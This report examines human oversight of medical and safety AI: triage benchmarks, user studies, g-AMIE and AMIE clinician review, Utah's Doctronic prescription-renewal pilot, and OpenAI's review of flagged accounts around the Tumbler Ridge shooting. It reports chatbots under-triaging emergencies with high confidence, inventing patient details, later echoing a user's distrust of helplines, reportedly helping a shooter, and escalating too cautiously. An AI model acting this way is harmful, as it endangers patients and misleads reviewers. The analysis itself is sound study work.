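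This weakens OpenAI's argument that follow-up questions would correct the errors in a single-turn test, since a chatbot that has already made a recommendation may never get the answer that would change it. The benchmark is limited, though, because GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and decided which action each response communicated. A person with public health training reviewed the cases GPT-5.5 flagged, and a medical trainee helped with the clinical questions. The models also received the patient's words at each stage without their own earlier replies, so CARE-Bench does not test a full conversation.

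*SIM-UT* (2026) tests longer exchanges. It ran simulated patients through more than 5,000 turns with three WhatsApp health chatbots that serve people in India, South Africa and Kenya. The simulated patients used several languages and were sometimes uncooperative. Unlike a vignette, this kind of test can detect a chatbot that recognizes an emergency in its second message but has dropped the warning by its sixth.

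### The same models with real people

Both approaches still make people seem easier to simulate than they are. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

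When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

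Information disappeared at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users had not given them enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with an incomplete description, and only 7 of those users added symptoms later. Second, many users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer. The chatbots had suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which only about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

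Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One chatbot conversation ended with advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other with advice to seek emergency care.

The models alone chose the wrong action almost half the time, so the common summary, that the models were good and the users were at fault, fits the identification of medical conditions better than the choice of action. OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and said it had since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Newer models may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than a volunteer working from a written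 paragraph, or less fully because of fear.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones. The models did better with these than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. So although *SIM-UT* and other simulations can reveal faults in a chatbot, they may not predict how often real patients will encounter them.

A more structured tool may be easier to use. In a randomized trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people who used the symptom checker Ada improved their triage accuracy from 53% to 65%, while ChatGPT users stayed at about 54%. Most of Ada's benefit was in cases where people could safely look after themselves. Ada users correctly identified 13% of these cases before using the tool and 37% afterwards, while ChatGPT users identified 16% before and 8% afterwards. Users of both tools recognized more emergencies afterwards,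 but neither increase was statistically significant.

The trial also measured how often people followed Ada's advice. People who had the wrong answer switched to Ada's correct one in only 63 of 170 cases, while those who had the right answer kept it in 21 of the 29 cases where Ada was wrong. This reluctance to switch protects people from a tool's mistakes but also makes them miss much of its good advice. Any estimate of a symptom checker's benefit that assumes patients follow its advice is therefore too high.

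### Triage at the hospital door

A triage nurse in an emergency department can see the patient, take a pulse and notice that someone is grey and sweating, but tests of language models on triage have mostly used written cases. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* summarizes an Italian study that compared ChatGPT with health professionals on 30 cases, using the Manchester Triage System, a standard set of urgency categories. The study concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to replace professional knowledge. A Turkish study of 50 cases found that ChatGPT assigned the detailed categories poorly but was better at identifying the most urgent patients.

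Both studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used earlier models. They also compare the software with staff, but a hospital would more plausibly have staff use it. A nurse who sees the software's rating might catch its mistake, or might lower her own correct rating to match. Accuracy on written cases can't predict which will happen more often, just as the models' scores alone did not predict how well Bean's participants would do.

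Professional judgement is also less fixed than the phrase "correct level" implies. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health test agreed closely when they worked from the same guidelines. But when Fraile Navarro's auditor gave opinions on 15 disputed responses, only 6 of those opinions fell within the accepted range. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often doctors disagree overall. It does mean that, by the same standard, doctors would also make some of the errors researchers count against chatbots.

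### Newer models, and what happens to patients

OpenAI replaced the version of ChatGPT Health that the Mount Sinai researchers had tested. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Physicians who compared written responses found that it missed fewer warning signs or referrals than older models or physicians did. In July, OpenAI opened the health feature to American adults and let them use their medical records across all their ChatGPT conversations, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company had found that more than 70% of health conversations were already taking place outside the separate health section.

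These are OpenAI's own evaluations, and ratings of written answers aren't comparable with the four-level test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, an outside study, gives some support for improvement but still found under-triage. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases were different from the Mount Sinai ones, so comparing ChatGPT-5.5's 8% with the earlier 52% doesn't measure progress.

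Asking a model how sure it is would probably not catch the remaining errors. In the psychiatric study of 15 chatbots, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged, so an escalation threshold based on the ratings would have missed them all. A clinician who reviews the consultation before the patient acts on it might do better, but the patient would have to wait.

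All of these studies use vignettes, which let researchers give every tool the same patient and know the intended answer. In studies with volunteers, such as Bean's, participants must also describe symptoms and decide whom to believe. Fewer studies involve people who are actually ill. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, noted that there was little evidence on patients with urgent conditions using these tools themselves, and set out to gather some in an emergency department. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, still described the safety data as limited and the earlier studies as small.

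People who have already come to an emergency department are also an unusual group, because they decided for themselves that they needed care. A study of them can't count the people a tool persuaded to stay at home.

Health systems often report how many users changed their plans. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* cites an Australian health system whose triage tool recommended less urgent services to more than half of the users who had planned an emergency visit. A Portuguese insurer reported 48%. These figures don't include what happened to the users afterwards, so they could represent hundreds of avoided waits or some dangerous delays.

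A pastor in Florida is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*. Even if a court accepts his account, one case can't establish how often this happens among the 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health each week. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow up a sample of users whom ChatGPT advised to wait and find out how many later needed emergency care. Hospitals that treat these patients may have no record that they asked a chatbot first.

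## Doctors who finish an AI consultation: g-AMIE and Utah's prescription pilot

A symptom checker leaves its users to find a doctor and describe their symptoms again. In some newer systems, the AI interviews the patient and, however confident it is, always hands the case to a clinician who makes or approves the decision.

The clinician can watch the conversation live or read it later. A clinician who watches live can step in before a mistake does any harm, but has to follow the whole chat. One who reads it later can do so at any hour, but the patient has to wait for an answer and may have left by the time the clinician thinks of another question.

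### An interview without advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called g-AMIE, or "guardrailed" AMIE, which interviews patients but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. This includes any diagnosis and any recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test or referral. Patients often ask for such advice, so a second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any advice it finds. When one patient asked about cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

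After the interview, g-AMIE writes a four-part note covering what the patient reported, any measurements or examination findings, the likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. An overseeing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side on a screen called the "clinician cockpit". The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

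If no physician reviews the case, the patient gets no advice. That is tolerable for a mild rash but dangerous for a heart attack. Read literally, the ban on advice even covers telling someone to go to hospital tonight, so a real service would need an exception for emergencies.

### Sixty acted consultations

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same ban. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played the patients in 60 text-only scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE and both groups. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

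| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters favourable on overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The overseers rejected g-AMIE's message in only 4 of the 60 scenarios, but they saw a possible clinical reason to edit the message in 45% of scenarios and the plan in 50%. They often added an important test or a more urgent level of care, and they shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

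Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies and most doctors do not usually consult by text. Overseers said that reviewing and editing took considerable effort and that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

The study's main limitation is that its patients were actors with scripts and known diagnoses. Real patients forget things and describe them badly, as Bean's volunteers did even with a written scenario in front of them. Real patients can also get sicker while waiting for the review. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The results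 support trying this arrangement with real patients, but they don't show that g-AMIE takes a better history than a doctor in a clinic.

### Edits that did not improve the diagnosis

Independent raters judged that the physician overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The overseers' edits improved the diagnoses made by physicians in 12 scenarios and those made by nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10.

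This may be partly because g-AMIE's drafts started out better, which left less room for improvement and made it easier for edits to do harm. The overseers and raters may also have wanted different things from a note. An overseer who deleted g-AMIE's long justification for a diagnosis made the note quicker to read, but a rater could have marked it down for the missing reasoning. The ratings may also not reflect the full benefit of review, since overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. These are good reasons not to conclude that review is useless, but the study doesn't show that a physician's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate.

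### A supervisor on the video call

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was allowed to suggest possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with the doctor.

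A physician watched each chat through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor's camera and microphone were off, but they had to interrupt in any of four situations:

- The patient might be about to harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

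No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors spoke to patients about a problem on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two were safety interventions, although neither counted as a stop. The supervisor also talked with every patient straight after the chat and could correct any remaining errors, so the study can't show what would have happened without a supervisor.

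A second handoff, to the doctor at the appointment, was less reliable. Research staff emailed the doctor a transcript and summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read either. Brodeur and colleagues expect this to improve once AMIE connects to the clinic's records.

Live supervision is also expensive, since each patient needs one physician for the chat and another clinician for the appointment. The telehealth company Alan uses a cheaper arrangement for its chatbot, Mo. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation.

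### What zero stops in 100 chats can establish

Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n when an event doesn't occur in n cases. If each chat has a probability p of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in n chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

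For 100 chats, the upper limit on the rate of stops is 3%. If the true rate were 1%, a study of this size would have no stops 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. The researchers also changed AMIE's underlying model after 50 chats because the first one had become too slow, so the limit for each model alone is 6%.

The same reasoning applies to small counts. Three remarks in 100 chats are compatible with a true rate of almost 8%.

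These limits apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. None of the participants went on to emergency care, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would make the triage errors researchers found in ChatGPT Health. A stop is also a supervisor's decision, so the number of stops would not include a harmful mistake that the supervisor overlooked. Patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

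### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the AMIE studies a physician is involved in every case, but Utah's pilot is designed to need physicians less over time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot in January as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year.

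Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list in the agreement includes vitamin D, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

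A patient who needs more of her blood pressure tablets verifies her identity and photographs the bottle, and Doctronic checks the prescription service Surescripts for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

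The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complicated or suggests a problem with the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. But if the software can't read the label or match the name to the patient, it gives her only an email address for technical support, which would not count as an escalation under the SCOPE definition.

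For renewals that the AI approves, the agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Patients | Renewals a physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement specifies the first 250 patients in total. That would average little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs on the list, so the AI could start renewing some drugs without prior review when no physician had ever checked how it handles them.

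### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

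For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Physician saw no need for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 (needless) |
| AI recommended renewal | 65 (missed) | 655 |

The physicians judged that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than the AI's approval, and the AI escalated about three-quarters of them. The 91% agreement rate is higher because it excludes the escalated cases. A missed escalation in this table isn't necessarily dangerous, since a physician who wants a recent blood test may still renew the drug once the result arrives.

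The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported after about three months that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had classified the disagreements between its AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. An outside team had found weaknesses that someone deliberately trying to trick the AI might exploit, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

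At that point a physician still had to authorize every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents reflected the work of the AI and the physician together. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the limit would be 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. A pilot of this size could not support the claim by Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

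### Objections from doctors

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not change treatment or handle controlled substances, according to TechTarget. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection is stronger for the later phases, when most patients will get their drugs without a physician's review.

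Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave a more specific example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's AI also asks about side effects and symptoms. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so for those patients the AI's questions may be an improvement.

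The AI also has less information than a patient's regular doctor. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. The five-month results suggest a practical reason for access, since laboratory results were among the things physicians wanted to see before renewing a prescription.

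Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. The contract preserves harmed patients' right to seek legal remedies. But the state also promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. The physician named on a prescription may therefore not have reviewed the case.

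The Food and Drug Administration is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### Every case or only the escalated ones

At the five-month percentages, physicians would review 280 of every 1,000 requests if they saw only the escalated ones. Reviewing the other 720 would find the 65 cases in which a physician wanted more information, or about one for every 11 extra reviews. The extra reviews seem worthwhile for a blood thinner but probably not for vitamin D. Utah's agreement reduces review as the AI serves more patients, but it could also keep prior review for the most dangerous drugs.

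If physicians saw only escalated cases, nobody would learn how many others the AI should have escalated. The monthly sample of the AI's approvals is meant to address this. For every 1,000 requests, a 5–10% sample would contain 36 to 72 renewals, including perhaps 3 to 7 of the 65 problem cases, though those patients might already have the drug. That sample is large enough to show within a few months if the rate of disagreement doubled. But if the AI handled 1,000 requests a month and made a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 approvals, the sample would catch such an error only about once every one to two years.

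### Whether the draft sways the doctor

Reviewing every case protects patients only if the reviewer thinks independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't raise it. A reviewer who has agreed with nine drafts may come to expect the tenth to be right. Developers who approve a coding agent's routine requests face a similar risk.

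The evidence from these projects is suggestive at best. The first diagnosis was wrong in about 18% of g-AMIE's cases, yet the overseers' edits improved the diagnosis in only 7%. The overseers may have deferred to the draft or not known the right answer. They also didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the draft, so the study can't distinguish trust in software from trust in any finished note.

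In the Boston clinic, doctors who had read AMIE's material said in 57% of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. They found the material helpful in 75% of those surveys, so the change could have been for the better. But some supervisors worried that doctors would anchor on AMIE's suggestions. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE and the doctors produced diagnoses of similar quality, although the two sets of diagnoses were not independent.

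Utah's physicians disagreed with almost a third of the escalations, so they weren't approving everything, but they judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a rash, the physician would see a record that looked complete but had no rash in it. g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs the scenario writers considered important. The clinicians asked about fewer, and nobody expects a good doctor to ask about all of them, but a reviewer can discover a missing question only by reading the transcript with that question in mind.

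One remedy is for physicians to record their own decision before they see the AI's, but they might then cling to it. In the Ada trial, most people who had already chosen a wrong answer kept it after the app gave them the right one. Doctronic could measure how the AI's recommendation affects physicians' decisions by hiding it in a random half of the cases and comparing the results. It could also add known errors to a few test cases and count how many the physicians catch. The first phase is the best time to run these tests, because a physician has to authorize each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

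## OpenAI's human reviewers and the Tumbler Ridge account

Doctronic's physicians can settle a case themselves by authorizing or refusing a renewal. The people who review alarming ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI have less power. They can close an account, but they can't visit the user or find out whether the user owns a gun. If they think someone is in danger, they have to hand the case on again, to the police or someone who knows the user.

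### From a flagged chat to the police

OpenAI described this process in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and in more detail in April 2026, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It has four steps when the danger is to other people:

1. Software scans conversations for signs of violence or other violations, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
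2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate.
3. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

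An AI system escalates the case in the first step, and after that people pass it to other people. The second step matters because software can miss intent. A novelist who asks for a violent scene may set off the scanner, but a reviewer who can see forty earlier messages about the plot will probably dismiss the case. Neither post gives a target time for any step.

### When the danger is to the user

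OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. It trains ChatGPT to direct people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The user still has to make the call, as with the crisis banner that appeared inconsistently in the ChatGPT Health test.

OpenAI also admitted that this protection can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may suggest a hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick alleges in a lawsuit over her daughter's death in July 2025 that ChatGPT first advised her daughter to seek help and later echoed the daughter's distrust of helplines, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. No court has tested the claim.

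OpenAI has since added two ways to alert someone the user knows. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations. Adults can choose a trusted contact. ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this person and encourages the user to get in touch directly, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*. A reviewer then checks the case before any message is sent, and OpenAI aims to complete this check in under an hour.

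The contact gets no transcript and learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, though a sister or close friend needs less context than a stranger would. Although an hour is quick for an office review, it is slow for someone in immediate danger, and a contact who is asleep may not see the message until morning.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a police referral.

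The Wall Street Journal reported that a group of OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold (retold in Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI later confirmed the main points of the story.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured 25 people, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards. The public learned about the ban from the Journal eleven days after the attack.

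Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct line to Canadian police and regular checks on the thresholds the software uses. Most importantly, the reviewers' criteria now allow for a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing in a chat. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account if the company discovered it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police.

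O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, so apparently before the attack. A company that loosens its criteria can also apply the new ones to accounts it has already banned, but O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI doing this.

### What is still only alleged

Outsiders can't judge the June decision properly because they haven't seen the conversations. OpenAI refused to show them to the province, and its lawyers are trying to keep them out of the public record. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on parts of the chat history that its reporter reviewed. He reports that Van Rootselaar went on discussing violence from the second account and that ChatGPT sometimes gave her practical help. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The material he describes mostly dates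 from after the ban, so readers can learn little from it about what the reviewers saw in June.

Accounts also differ on how many employees wanted to call the police. In *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, McIntyre (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim two people who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived with severe injuries, put the number at 12 in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Both could be right if ten colleagues who hadn't reviewed the account agreed with the two who had.

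Nobody can know what a referral would have achieved. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Van Rootselaar had a history of psychiatric hospitalization, according to Mother Jones, and officers who knew about that history and the chats might have taken the threat seriously. Or they might have visited in June, found no grounds to act and closed the file. American prosecutors allege that another person, who has pleaded not guilty, gave Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the attack. If so, some of the planning began after OpenAI's decision.

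### Credible but not imminent

The handoff to humans got further than in many cases where an AI system fails. The software flagged the conversations, people read them, and at least some of them took the possibility of violence seriously enough to discuss calling the police. The dispute is about the threshold for referring the case outside the company.

That threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the reviewers and their leaders may have disagreed about only one of these. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so even someone who had foreseen it exactly might have hesitated to call it imminent in June. If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, the leaders could have overruled them and still have applied the company's rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was at fault.

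Requiring imminence is sensible when deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight, but it works badly for a user who might become dangerous over several months, when the police would have time to look into the case slowly. OpenAI's wording still requires an "imminent and credible risk", but OpenAI says it would now refer the June account, which implies that it reads "imminent" more loosely than it did.

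The evidence was also split between organizations. OpenAI's reviewers had the chats, but no access to medical or police records. The police could have checked for earlier incidents at the address, but didn't know the chats existed. A reviewer who waits for enough evidence to be sure may never get it, because another organization holds the missing facts.

OpenAI's default action made this worse. When the company doesn't call the police about a violent account, it bans the account. The ban stops the user from getting more help from that account, but it also keeps the company from seeing what the user does next, unless it recognizes them when they return.

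### How many harmless users a lower threshold would report

If a company reported every worrying account, nearly all the reports would concern harmless people, because planned attacks are even rarer than emergencies among a symptom checker's users. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year, and 25 of them are planning an attack and mention it in their chats. The software flags 20 of the 25. It also flags one in every 5,000 of the other users, or about 20,000 accounts. Reviewers then decide which of the flagged users to report.

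| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless users reported, out of 20,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total reports | 108 | 1,016 |
| Chance that a reported user is planning an attack | 7.4% | 1.6% |

With the looser threshold, the reviewers still clear 95% of the harmless users, but more than 98% of their reports are about harmless people. They find eight more planners and report 900 more harmless users, or about 112 for each extra planner. If the police prevent one attack for every four planners they hear about, the reviewers report 450 more harmless users for each additional attack prevented.

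Whether that is too many depends on what the police do with a report. Most people would probably accept 450 discreet checks of police records to prevent a school shooting. Sending armed officers to 450 homes is harder to justify, because some of the people there will be in a psychiatric crisis and a visit could end in injury or death.

Better judgement would help more than a different threshold. If expert reviewers could find the same 16 planners while reporting only 300 harmless users, the number of harmless users reported for each extra planner found would fall from 112 to 25. This is the best argument for OpenAI's decision to bring in experts.

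### Families, officials and the case against reporting

The families think OpenAI had more than enough evidence. Based on what he understood of the chats, John Rice, their lead Canadian lawyer, called the attack "specific, predictable, and preventable". Edmonds asked what the company could have lost by making a short phone call, and whether it was protecting its profits or its users' illusion of anonymity. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said technology companies had been left to regulate themselves for too long, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

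Their strongest argument is that a company that keeps a credible but uncertain threat to itself leaves the risk with people who don't know about it and never agreed to it. The police routinely deal with ambiguous warnings and can make inquiries that a chatbot company can't.

Other people object to any reporting. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were "incensed". After Tumbler Ridge, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy called automatic reporting "more complicated than it sounds" in *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* It asked Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, about the question. Signal can't read its users' messages, so it could not make such reports.

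The mental health objection concerns people who would never hurt anyone. Someone with frightening, unwanted thoughts of violence may tell a chatbot because they are too ashamed to tell a doctor. If they expect a police visit, they may tell nobody and never see the helpline number. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for self-harm cases, which it does not refer to police, but self-harm and violence cases overlap. According to Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar also discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

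A looser reporting threshold therefore calls for a gentler response than an emergency call would bring. The direct contact that O'Leary promised could provide this if the officers who receive the reports have time to check records, consult a mental health team and decide that most cases need no visit.

### Courts, regulators and Bill C-34

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the attack. The plaintiffs include survivors, bereaved families, the school district and the province, which also wants money for a new school. The families sued in California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000.

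On 18 November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all the cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the American constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a court should extend the duty to a company whose staff had reviewed the threat.

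British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. It would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. A new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should call the police, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*, but the official descriptions don't mention a fixed duty to do so. Companies that break the law could pay up to C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever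 is greater.

Guidance could at least give every company the same threshold, which a public body would have to defend, but it could also raise constitutional problems. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists free expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. The bill had reached second reading by August, and the government expects to need 18 months to set up the regulator after the bill passes, so guidance is unlikely before 2028.

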